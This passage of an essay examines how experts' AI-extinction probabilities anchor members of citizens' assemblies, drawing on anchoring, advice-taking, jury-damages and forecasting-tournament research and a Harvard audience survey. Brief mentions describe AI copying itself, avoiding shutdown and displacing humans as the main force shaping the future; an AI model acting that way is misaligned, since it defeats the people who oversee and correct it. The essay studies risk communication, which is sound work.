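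The essay also shows that averaging experts' log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others, this method gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. An assembly could have this problem if its experts divided the future into extinction, survival without control, and neither. Someone would then have to rescale the results or explain the missing percentage points.

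Defenders of averaging log-odds answer that extreme forecasts often come from people who know more. One commenter on the essay simulated experts who all watched the same situation develop but stopped watching at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme figures more influence did better than the mean. The commenter added that log-odds averages and medians had also done better than means on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

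That argument is weaker for AI extinction, where the extreme figures lie at both ends of the scale. If one expert says 99.9% and another says 0.01%, greater knowledge can explain the confidence of at most one of them. Metaculus could also check its forecasts against what happened, which no one can do for extinction. The drawback of log-odds, according to the essay, is that a single unreliable source can move the average without limit. The mean protects against this when the panel is large, but with five experts one person can still move it by up to 20 percentage points.

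None of these averages is right if the experts have independent evidence. In another of the essay's examples, two experts start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim and both end at 25%. Someone who learned both sets of evidence should end at 10%, below either expert. If the experts had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. To combine a panel's figures this way, the organiser would need to know each expert's starting probability and how much of their evidence they share, which experts on AI risk rarely state.

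Listeners may also fail to allow for shared evidence. Strueder and Windschitl write that past research suggests people often ignore whether advisers reached their forecasts independently. If the experts who said 10% and 20% work in the same office and have argued about the question for years, the panel has fewer than five independent opinions, but listeners will probably count five.

Averages and tables of figures also leave out experts who decline to give a number, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. An organiser who chooses only experts with published probabilities therefore excludes one side of a dispute about whether such probabilities mean anything.

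### What members do with a list of figures

Members may also combine the figures themselves, but they are unlikely to do it as a statistician would. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students for the dates of 24 historical events. The students then saw two, four or eight other students' estimates for each event and could revise their own. A bonus for accuracy gave them a reason to use the advice well. They became more accurate, but they gave little weight to estimates far from their own first answer, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call *egocentric trimming*.

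On the invented panel, egocentric trimming would leave members further apart than a shared list suggests. Imagine that each member drops the two figures furthest from their own and averages the rest with their first estimate. A member who started at 1% would drop 95% and 20%, and end at

(1 + 0.4 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 4.1%.

A member who started at 60% would drop 0.4% and 5%, and end at

(60 + 10 + 20 + 95) / 4 ≈ 46%.

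Both readers have read the same five figures, and both can say they took most of the experts into account. The rule exaggerates what people do, since the students gave less weight to distant opinions but did not always discard them.

Yaniv and Milyavsky found that trimming can improve accuracy if people drop the opinions furthest from the group's consensus instead of those furthest from their own. This makes sense for historical dates, because an estimate two centuries away from all the others is probably a mistake. It is less clearly right for a forecast that nobody can check. An organiser who dropped the 95% figure as an outlier would be assuming that four experts who agree on a lower figure are right, and the assembly may have met to consider whether they are.

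A summary figure could reduce these differences, because everyone would see the same average, but it could also become the most influential number in the booklet. In *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's*, Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt set out to replicate and explain an earlier finding that people follow the combined advice of several advisers more than a single adviser's. If that holds for extinction risk, "the panel's average was 26%" would shift members' estimates more than one expert's 26%. Giving the average more weight is generally reasonable, since an average of several opinions tends to be more accurate than one opinion. But here the average depends on the formula used and on whether one person accepted an invitation.

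Replacing the figures with words would cause a different problem. In Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2022), which reports eight studies with 7,334 participants, people typically averaged numerical forecasts, so two forecasts of 60% left them at about 60%. With verbal forecasts, they more often acted as if counting votes, concluding that an event was "very likely" after two advisers each called it "likely". Five experts who each call extinction "unlikely" might therefore leave an audience more reassured than any of the experts. That extra reassurance would be justified if the five had independent evidence, but not if they had read the same papers.

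### First, last or both

After choosing the figures, the organiser has to decide which to present first. The studies of single anchors do not show what happens when the first figure is followed by one that would move estimates in the opposite direction.

Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, tested this with 388 people in Prague. Each answered 22 questions on different scales, such as the weight of a donkey in kilograms. Before some questions, participants estimated the weight of a fox, an elephant, or both in either order, so the anchors were their own earlier answers.

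Estimating the elephant first raised estimates for the target by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with people who estimated only the target. Estimating the fox first lowered them by 0.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people estimated both animals before the target, their target estimates were 0.12 standard deviations above the comparison group's if the elephant came second and 0.02 above if the fox did. The later anchor seemed to have slightly more influence. A difference this large between the two orders would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so Bahník and colleagues treat it as a result to test again.

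A firmer result was that estimating one anchor affected the estimate of another. People gave the fox a higher weight if they had just estimated the elephant's. Something similar could happen on a stage. If the first speaker says 20% and the second has no settled figure, the second may say 8% instead of 5%, and the audience will think the two agree more than they do. Experts who have already published a number are less free to shift it toward the previous speaker's.

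If anchors work only by changing how people use the response scale, as Frederick and Mochon suggested, the latest number on that scale should always override earlier ones. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random numbers, all on one scale, before they estimated anything. The numbers still influenced estimates of the objects they had been paired with, despite the many other numbers in between. If an assembly hears 10% for extinction and then 60% for job losses, the first figure will probably still influence its estimates of extinction risk.

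The experiment most like a briefing comes from criminal law. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a realistic file on a manslaughter case, in which a man had struck his partner's lover with a bottle in a bar. The students read the closing speeches of the prosecution and the defence, each with a demand for a certain prison term, and then passed sentence. One speech was on the front of a page and the other on the back. Imhoff and Nickolaus varied both the demands and the order, with these results in months:

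| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands affected the sentences the students gave, but the order of the demands made no detectable difference. When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, the students added about 14 months, and when the defence asked for 48 months less, they took off about 17. The average sentence followed the average of the two demands.

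Individual students' sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. With demands 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 months in one order and 21 in the other. With demands 126 months apart but the same average, it was about 30. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, and that the average only looks like a compromise. The data also fit a milder explanation, in which every student compromised but some leaned towards the prosecution and others towards the defence. Their sentences would also spread out as the demands moved apart. Under either explanation, an assembly that hears 0.4% and 20% could finish with the same mean as before but much less agreement.

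Research on the order of opposing arguments, rather than numbers, is much older, and its results conflict. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a 1925 study by Lund, in which the first message was more persuasive, and mock-trial experiments from 1938 and 1986, in which the evidence presented last counted for more. In a California court, sentences closely followed the probation officer's recommendation, which was the first thing the judge received. Order could explain this, but the officer presumably recommended longer terms for worse crimes, so the severity of the crimes could also explain it.

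Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) attributed part of this conflict to how people reach their conclusions. People who revise their opinion after each piece of evidence tend to give the latest piece more weight, while those who hear a short series of simple items and answer once at the end are more likely to favour the early ones.

Revising in steps favours the latest figure. Suppose a member starts at 5% and moves 30% of the way towards each expert in turn. If 0.4% comes first and 20% second, the estimate goes from 5% to 3.6% and then to 8.5%. In the opposite order, it goes from 5% to 9.5% and then to 6.8%. The order matters because the second move reduces the first expert's effect by 30%. Over the full panel, the same member would end near 36% if they heard the figures in rising order, from 0.4% to 95%, and near 12% if they heard them in falling order. The gap would be smaller in practice,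 because few people who start at 5% would move 30% of the way to 95%.

This suggests that the first figure is most likely to dominate when members make up their minds early and hear the later figures as repetition. The last figure should dominate when members revise their estimates after each talk, for instance because a moderator polls them each time. Order should matter least when members have all the figures on a page and answer once, as in the sentencing study. The law students in that study could reread the first speech, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that this may have weakened an effect of order, but they add that judges have notes too. No experiment has compared these conditions using extinction probabilities. An organiser who draws the order by lot at least avoids choosing which expert benefits from it.

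### Damages demands and the defence's answer

Civil trials show what happens when one side proposes an extreme figure and the other must decide whether to counter with its own. Researchers have studied this situation more than any other case of competing numbers because lawyers have money at stake.

Chapman and Bornstein (1996) asked students to act as jurors in a simulated personal-injury case and varied how much the injured person demanded. *Anchoring Bias in Jury Trials*, a page by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, reports that larger demands produced larger awards when everything else was equal. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh the Prejudicial Impact of an Outsized Request for Punitive Damages* (2014) describes what seems to be the same experiment, with four demands ranging from $100 to $1 billion.

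A number can raise awards even when it is meant to limit them. LexBlog also reports that the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski asked Canadian trial judges to set damages for pain and suffering in an invented case. He reminded half of them that Canadian law caps such damages at $300,000. Those judges awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others. A briefing writer who tries to reassure members with "none of our experts puts the risk above 20%" may likewise raise the estimates of those who had a much lower number in mind.

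The units of a damages request can also affect the award. In *All anchors are not created equal*, McAuliff and Bornstein had 180 jury-eligible people from Southern California read about a driver who had hit an 18-year-old pedestrian (a case outlined in Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*). Some people read no request. The others read a request for about $175,000, expressed either as a lump sum or as $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month for two years. The lump sum and the hourly rate produced larger awards than the monthly rate or no request. Probabilities can also be stated in different units. An expert who expects a constant risk can call it 1% a year or 9.6% a decade, and an organiser who lists one expert's annual figure beside another's figure for the century makes the first expert look calmer.

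The defence in such a case has a dilemma. If it proposes a lower sum, jurors may think it has admitted fault, and if it stays silent, the only number in the room is the other side's. In 2016 John Campbell and colleagues tested the options with a shortened medical malpractice trial. The patient's lawyer demanded either $250,000 or $5 million for harm other than financial loss. The defence replied in one of three ways:

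- It said that any award should be no more than $50,000.
- It ignored the demand.
- It attacked the demand as outrageous without naming a sum.

The mock jurors decided alone, and Campbell's team then simulated juries by combining each person's decision with those of eleven others chosen at random.

The $5 million demand made jurors slightly less willing to find the doctor liable, but the larger awards far outweighed this effect. Naming $50,000 did not make jurors more likely to find the doctor liable, contrary to what defence lawyers fear.

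It is less clear whether the counter-figure reduced the awards. Magnus (2026), in *Anchors Away*, a paper for defence lawyers, reports that it cut them by 43% compared with ignoring the demand and by 76% compared with attacking it. Those percentages imply that attacking the demand without giving a number led to awards more than twice as high as ignoring it did. But Campbell and colleagues concluded that the choice of reply made some difference only against the lower demand, and that none of the replies was an effective antidote to the $5 million demand, so Magnus's percentages do not establish a general result. In the other two experiments he lists, a counter-figure reduced awards in one from 2002 and had no effect in one from 2006.

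Sceptics about AI extinction face a similar dilemma. A scientist who thinks the idea is nonsense may refuse to name a probability, because giving even 0.01% seems to concede that the question makes sense. But if another speaker says 20%, the refusal leaves members with only that figure. The malpractice experiment suggests that naming a low figure would concede less than the sceptic fears, and that ridiculing the high figure would not be a substitute. It also suggests that one low figure may do little to offset a very high one.

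The analogy is limited because a jury that finds for the patient must award a sum of money, whereas an assembly usually writes recommendations. A number is therefore the natural starting point for the jury, and any influence on it shows in the verdict. Assembly members could all double their estimates of extinction risk and still recommend the same audits of AI laboratories. There is also no correct sum for pain and suffering, so a juror with no other way to choose one may rely on the demand more than an assembly member, who can say "I don't know".

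Jurors also know that both lawyers work for a client, whereas assembly members may assume an invited expert is neutral and discount the figure less. Finally, damages have no upper limit, while probabilities stop at 100%, so two probabilities can differ a hundredfold or a millionfold, as the demands did, only if the lower one is small.

### Why a low and a high figure need not cancel out

The law students' average sentence stayed about the same when both sides made their demands more extreme by equal amounts. An organiser might hope to do the same by pairing an expert who says 0.4% with one who says 20%. In percentage points, however, these figures are not equally far from most people's estimates. A member who starts at 5% is 4.6 points above the first and 15 points below the second. If the member gives each expert's figure a weight of 0.2, the new estimate is

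5 + 0.2 × (0.4 − 5) + 0.2 × (20 − 5) ≈ 7.1%.

On the log-odds scale, the lower figure is the more distant one. The member starts at −2.94, and the experts are at −5.52 and −1.39. The same weights now give

−2.94 + 0.2 × (−5.52 + 2.94) + 0.2 × (−1.39 + 2.94) ≈ −3.15,

which is a probability of about 4.1%. The pair that alarms the member on one scale reassures the same member on the other, and nobody has established which scale describes how people respond to extinction probabilities.

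To balance 0.4% for this member, the second expert would have to say 9.6% if people respond in percentage points, or 41% if they respond in log-odds. The figure needed would be different for members with other starting estimates. Someone who starts at 1% would need a second figure of 1.6% or 2.5%, and someone who starts at 50% would need 99.6% on both scales. In an audience like the one at Harvard, where the mean was about 50% before the event, 0.4% and 20% would both have lowered a typical listener's estimate.

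Balancing experts' figures is even harder when people weight them unequally. People give less weight to advice the further it lies from their own view. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces this finding to experiments in which Yaniv gave people near, intermediate and far estimates of historical dates. A distant figure can still move an estimate more than a near one, even if it gets much less weight. If the member at 5% gave the panel's 95% a weight of only 0.05, their estimate would rise by 4.5 percentage points, while a weight of 0.5 on the 0.4% would lower it by 2.3. If the same weights were applied in log-odds, the 0.4% would have a much larger effect than the 95%. An organiser who invites one alarming and one reassuring expert has represented both views, but cannot assume that their figures will leave the members' estimates unchanged.

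## What briefing and discussion do to estimates

The participants in these experiments mostly worked alone, whereas members of an assembly read the experts' figures and then discuss them for hours, usually in small groups with a moderator. Discussion could correct a misleading figure if someone in the group has good reason to doubt it. But all the members have read the same booklet, and they may not notice that it gave them the same starting point.

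### Whether groups correct an anchor

Lukas Meub and Till Proeger tested whether groups resist anchors better than individuals do, according to an online outline of their draft paper, *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015). People working alone or in groups of three answered five questions about facts, five about likelihoods and five about prices. Meub and Proeger chose the anchors by Jacowitz and Kahneman's method. Participants earned more for better answers.

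Across all fifteen questions, the anchoring index was 0.52 for individuals and 0.34 for groups, so discussion seemed to remove about a third of the effect. But the groups' advantage was on the factual questions. On likelihoods and prices, Meub and Proeger found them no better than individuals. An extinction probability is a likelihood, so an organiser shouldn't count on discussion to reduce anchoring by a third. (Groups may have had some advantage on the other questions that was too small to detect. If the overall index is a simple average, the factual questions could explain the whole difference only if the groups' index on them was 0.54 lower than the individuals'.)

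Groups probably do better on factual questions because one member can show the others that an answer is right. If three people are estimating the length of a river and one of them once read the figure in an atlas, the others will usually accept it, and the anchor no longer affects the group's estimate. No member of an assembly can have looked up the true probability of extinction, so the members can only compromise or defer to whoever sounds most certain. Neither helps if the same number has influenced all of them.

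Discussion didn't seem to make people more aware of anchoring either. When Meub and Proeger asked participants whether they had noticed any, those who had worked in groups answered much like those who had worked alone.

*The effects of group decisions and group-shifts on use of the anchoring* reports a slightly more encouraging result, from an experiment with the same sequence as an assembly weekend. People saw a high or low anchor and made a decision alone, then with a group, then alone again. The groups were about as susceptible to the anchor as individuals, but discussion led people to choose answers further from the anchor than their first ones. Part of this movement may have come simply from reconsidering the question, which people can also do by themselves.

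An assembly that hears a panel of experts has several anchors. Whyte and Sebenius (1997) did early work on how groups respond to several anchors, in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* tested individuals and groups of three on a standard business problem, in which a seller has to order newspapers before knowing the demand. Participants had several pieces of information they could use as a starting point. They didn't always start from the same one, but tended to choose a value closer to the best order. Groups were as inclined to anchor as individuals, but made fewer errors.

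The newsvendor's best order follows from the costs and the likely demand, so people have some way to tell a good starting point from a bad one. An assembly member who has heard 0.4% and 20% has much less information for judging them, and might start from whichever came first. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only the low one and people who saw only the high one, but the first anchor had more influence. The sentencing study found no such order effect. If the first speaker's figure carries extra weight in an assembly, discussion is unlikely to cancel it, because all the members heard the speakers in the same order.

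An anchor could influence a group by changing what each member thinks before anyone speaks, or by distorting the discussion, for instance by leading members to mention only the facts that fit the number. De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, looked for both effects in three studies of group decisions. They found evidence that anchors affect individual preferences early on, and no evidence that they bias the exchange of information. This is further reason to doubt the selective-recall theory, according to which a low figure would fill the discussion with reassuring arguments.

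De Wilde and colleagues also found less anchoring in groups whose members had to account for how they reached their decision or were competing with one another. Only the cooperative groups clearly followed the anchor, and most assemblies ask their members to cooperate. If the effect does occur before discussion starts, the briefing booklet has already had most of its influence by the time members begin to talk.

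### Different evidence and the same number

Discussion is rightly known to improve judgment, even though it does not remove anchoring. Group members know different things and make different mistakes, so combining their views partly cancels their individual errors. It does not cancel errors they all share, such as anchoring on the same figure.

Suppose twelve members estimate a probability. Each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points for personal reasons unrelated to anyone else's, and a figure in the booklet has pushed all twelve estimates up by 4 points. If the group averages its members' answers, the personal errors shrink to

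10 / √12 ≈ 2.9 points,

but the push is still 4 points. The expected squared error falls from 10² + 4² = 116 for a member alone to 10²/12 + 4² ≈ 24 for the group. The group is far more accurate than its members. But the booklet's share of the squared error has risen from 14% to 66%, so most of the remaining error is due to the booklet. The newsvendor experiment had a similar outcome, with fewer errors but the same tendency to anchor.

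Members' estimates may move closer together, which organisers often take as a good sign, either because members learn from one another or because they follow an expert's figure. Suppose the booklet quotes an expert who says 5%, and five members then start at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 54%, an average of 20%. If they listen to one another and each moves halfway towards the group's average, they end at 10.5%, 12.5%, 15%, 25% and 37%. If they ignore one another and each moves halfway towards the expert, they end at 3%, 5%, 7.5%, 17.5% and 29.5%. The spread halves in both cases, so a researcher who measured only the spread couldn't tell which had happened. The average stays at 20% if they learned from one another but falls to 12.5% if they followed the booklet.

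Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Psychologists call this *group polarization*. *Making better decisions in groups* describes how a group with a risk-inclined majority may take more risk than its members would have taken alone, while a group with a cautious majority becomes even more cautious. Jury members tend to move towards harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating. One explanation is that people who lean weakly one way hear new arguments for that side, in which case a stronger opinion may be reasonable. Another is that people who are unsure of their preferences take cues from those around them.

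The malpractice experiment could not have shown this process because its juries were simulated. If a large demand has already moved most jurors towards a high award, a real discussion might raise the award further. Suppose that 45 of 100 members in one assembly think the danger is serious after reading "0.4%", and 55 of 100 in another do after reading "10 to 20%". The difference is only ten members, but it changes which side has the majority. If discussion then strengthens the majority's view in each assembly, the two could end up differing by many more than ten members.

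Nobody has tested this chain of events with AI risk, and it isn't inevitable. A moderator can make sure the minority speaks, and deliberative polls often reduce polarization. Past comparisons of groups with individuals also give little basis for a general prediction. According to *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, an article about how examiners judge students, groups weaken some biases, strengthen some and reproduce others, in no consistent pattern.

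### Forecasters who had already made up their minds

All of these experiments used questions on which participants had no settled view. People who have thought about AI risk for years respond very differently to other people's estimates.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, but that neither group materially changed the other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI.

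Neither a simple account of anchoring nor a simple account of learning explains this result well. Both sides had months to take in the other's figures, so anchoring should have shifted their estimates. Learning should also have moved each side at least a little, unless that side had reason to think the other was worse at judging such things.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when a forecast concerns the distant future because there is less risk of an embarrassing miss. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That isn't conclusive, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. But the same people also overestimated how high other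 participants' long-range forecasts would be, which is harder to explain by when they expect dangerous AI to arrive.

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the smaller project that Ezra Karger described to Luisa Rodriguez. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it took place in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven were specialists who were concerned about it. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

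They estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than a trillion dollars a year. A future in which people live comfortably under the control of machines would not have counted, though it might in the surveys of AI researchers.

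*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives each group's median at the start and at the end. The last two columns here show the weight of advice that these medians imply, taking each group's starting median as its first estimate and the other group's as the advice.

| Group | Start | End | Weight of advice, probabilities | Weight of advice, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
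| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Measured in probabilities, only the concerned group moved towards the other's estimates, but in log-odds both groups moved very slightly and by similar amounts. All four weights are well below 0.39, the average in studies of advice, where participants had usually formed their first estimate minutes earlier.

The participants probably persuaded one another even less than these small weights suggest. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They had learned this from the news, not from the sceptics. A comparison group that made forecasts over the same weeks without discussion might have shown much of the same decline.

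Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely to come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

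The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

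The two groups still differed in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. An assembly that invites one person from each camp should not expect them to agree on a figure by the end of the hearing.

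Citizens may be easier to move than the forecasters were. The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, and a person known for an estimate of 0.1% or 25% has a reason to defend it. Most assembly members have never stated an extinction probability to anyone. The few who are campaigners, or who have read about the subject for years, may well behave more like the forecasters.

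### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test on ordinary listeners is a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes to present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares ran the survey together and reported it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure opinions that he had tried to change.

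Before and after the event, the audience answered the same question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question had no deadline and included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", each with a verbal label, such as "unlikely" for "5–20%". Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints of these ranges.

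About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who took both surveys. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 went up and 6 went down, so a headline that used the midpoints of the median ranges to say the audience's estimate had jumped from 50% to 70% would be misleading. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 8,000 tries.

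People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Said they had previously heard or read | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it, and must also have raised their answer for the totals to match.) In the last row, two people out of ten lowered their answer, which could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is clearer and fits what happened with the forecasters. Newcomers are the people in this audience most like assembly members.

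Participants at all levels of familiarity started with similar estimates, but the newcomers finished higher than the people who had read a great deal. Learning from the arguments would explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more, since people who had heard the arguments before would already have taken them into account. But then those people should also have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they didn't. Perhaps people who know the subject well have also met good counterarguments that there isn't time to cover in an hour. Or part of the newcomers' increase may have been temporary and would have faded by June, which Kestin and Soares could not check because they surveyed participants only on the night.

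Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and people who had heard only a little about the subject gained 0.80. People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were revising their beliefs in response to what they heard. Hütter and Fiedler found a link between confidence and following advice, which gives this interpretation some support. Still, an hour is a short time for a question on which specialists disagree, and a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right.

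The evening had no control group, so we do not know how a similar audience would have answered the second survey after an hour on some other topic. A few people would have changed their answers anyway, and some may have felt expected to give a high answer after such a talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If Soares had failed to impress them, the matched group overstates his effect. Everyone had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and they heard only one invited speaker.

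We also don't know whether a quoted figure played any part. Kestin and Soares do not report whether anyone on stage gave a probability, though somebody could check the public recording. The direction of the change is some evidence against a large effect of the best-known survey figures, since a median of 5% or 10% would have pulled most of this audience down. Either nobody emphasised such a figure or the arguments outweighed it. The book's title contains no number, but it suggests a probability close to 100% if someone builds the kind of AI that the book is about.

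Estimates rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points at Harvard but only about 1.3 points among people who read AI Impacts' short written arguments. The audiences and answer formats differed, but an hour with a committed advocate apparently raises estimates more than a paragraph of text does. An expert who gives a figure in person may likewise have more influence than one whose figure appears in a booklet, and organisers would then need to choose speakers as carefully as printed material.

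### What deliberative polls can measure

A deliberative poll avoids several weaknesses of the Harvard survey. Its participants come from a random sample, so they are not simply the people who wanted to attend, and they can question competing experts instead of a single advocate. Many deliberative polls also have a control group, so the organisers can separate the effect of the event from that of the news.

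Suppose a poll on AI had surveyed people at the start of September 2026 and again three weeks later, after a weekend of deliberation. In between came Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his public warning. If the participants' average extinction probability rose from 12% to 18%, some of that rise might be due to the news. If the control group's average rose from 12% to 15% over the same weeks, the effect of the deliberation would be

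(18 − 12) − (15 − 12) = 3 percentage points.

A survey without a control group would have reported a rise of 6 points and credited it all to the event.

The 3 points would still combine the effects of everything the participants went through, including the booklet, the speakers, the conversations at the table and perhaps a change in how they used the percentage scale. To isolate the effect of a figure in the booklet, the organisers would have to assign different versions of the booklet at random, because a comparison with a control group that never sees any booklet can't separate that effect from the others.

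The most recent national deliberation on AI in the United States took place in October 2025. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's law on consumer protection and AI, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing, but not chatbots or other systems that generate text and images. The topics included consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use these algorithms. An extinction probability would have been of little relevance to these topics.

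Samples of this size could detect a large effect on extinction estimates but not a small one. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible for a question that draws many answers near zero and some near 100%, the difference between the final averages of 202 participants and 273 controls has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. That is small enough to detect a rise as large as the one at Harvard, but not the average effect of AI Impacts' written arguments. For the Colorado samples, the margin is about 9 points. Analysing each person's change from their first answer would reduce these margins. But people at the same table influence one another, so 202 participants provide less information than 202 people answering independently.

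Other deliberations have dealt with AI in more familiar forms, but not with extinction. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum organised with Meta in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should interact with humans. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum, in which several companies jointly consulted the public about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

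Deliberative polls on environmental risk might offer a precedent, but the largest recent American one, "America in One Room: Climate and Energy", also asked about policy. It had 962 participants in 2021 and is one of four polls that *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. All four measured participants' opinions of specific proposals, including targets for fossil-fuel emissions and alternative sources of energy. Someone who supports a stricter target after a weekend of discussion may have come to think that climate change is more dangerous, or may have learned that the target would cost less than they feared. A change in support therefore doesn't show whether the person's estimate of the danger has changed, or in which direction.

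Nobody seems to have run a deliberative poll that asks for the probability of human extinction from AI. Deliberative polls on other subjects show that balanced briefing and discussion can substantially change a random sample's average opinion, so participants' extinction probabilities may well change too. We can't infer from them in which direction or by how much.

Hewitt and colleagues also provide some evidence on which part of a deliberation changes people's opinions. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals from a set of 65, all taken from the four deliberative polls. The rest were a control group and discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed policy with a chatbot, but the control group showed no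 such pattern.

If ten minutes alone with a chatbot can move average opinion in roughly the same direction as a weekend with other citizens, much of the change in a deliberative poll may come from the information and arguments people receive rather than from talking to one another. De Wilde and colleagues' finding that anchors take effect before discussion also suggests this. However, the chatbot conversations and the polls matched far from perfectly, and similar outcomes can have different causes.

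In the original polls, participants' views moved closer together, and so did the average views of Democrats and Republicans. After the chatbot conversations, however, views were slightly further apart than before, although the difference from the control group was small enough to be due to chance. Opinions may move closer together because people talk with others who disagree. If so, discussion could make an assembly's extinction estimates more alike without removing the effect of a figure that all its members had read.

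## When a shifted estimate changes a recommendation

A quoted figure could shift every member's estimate without changing an assembly's recommendations. Whether the recommendations change depends on how far members' estimates are from the point at which they would change their minds about a policy.

### A threshold for action

Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure against it costs C and removes a share r of the risk. On average the measure prevents a loss of p·r·L, so it is worth taking when p·r·L is greater than C, or equivalently when

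p > C / (rL).

Suppose a slowdown in AI development would do a thousandth as much harm as extinction and remove a tenth of the extinction risk. The slowdown is worthwhile only if that risk is above 0.001 / 0.1 = 1%. A member who accepts 0.38%, the median among the persuasion tournament's superforecasters, should vote against it, and a member who accepts the experts' 3% should vote for it. Two members whose estimates are 5% and 20% should both vote for it, although their estimates are much further apart.

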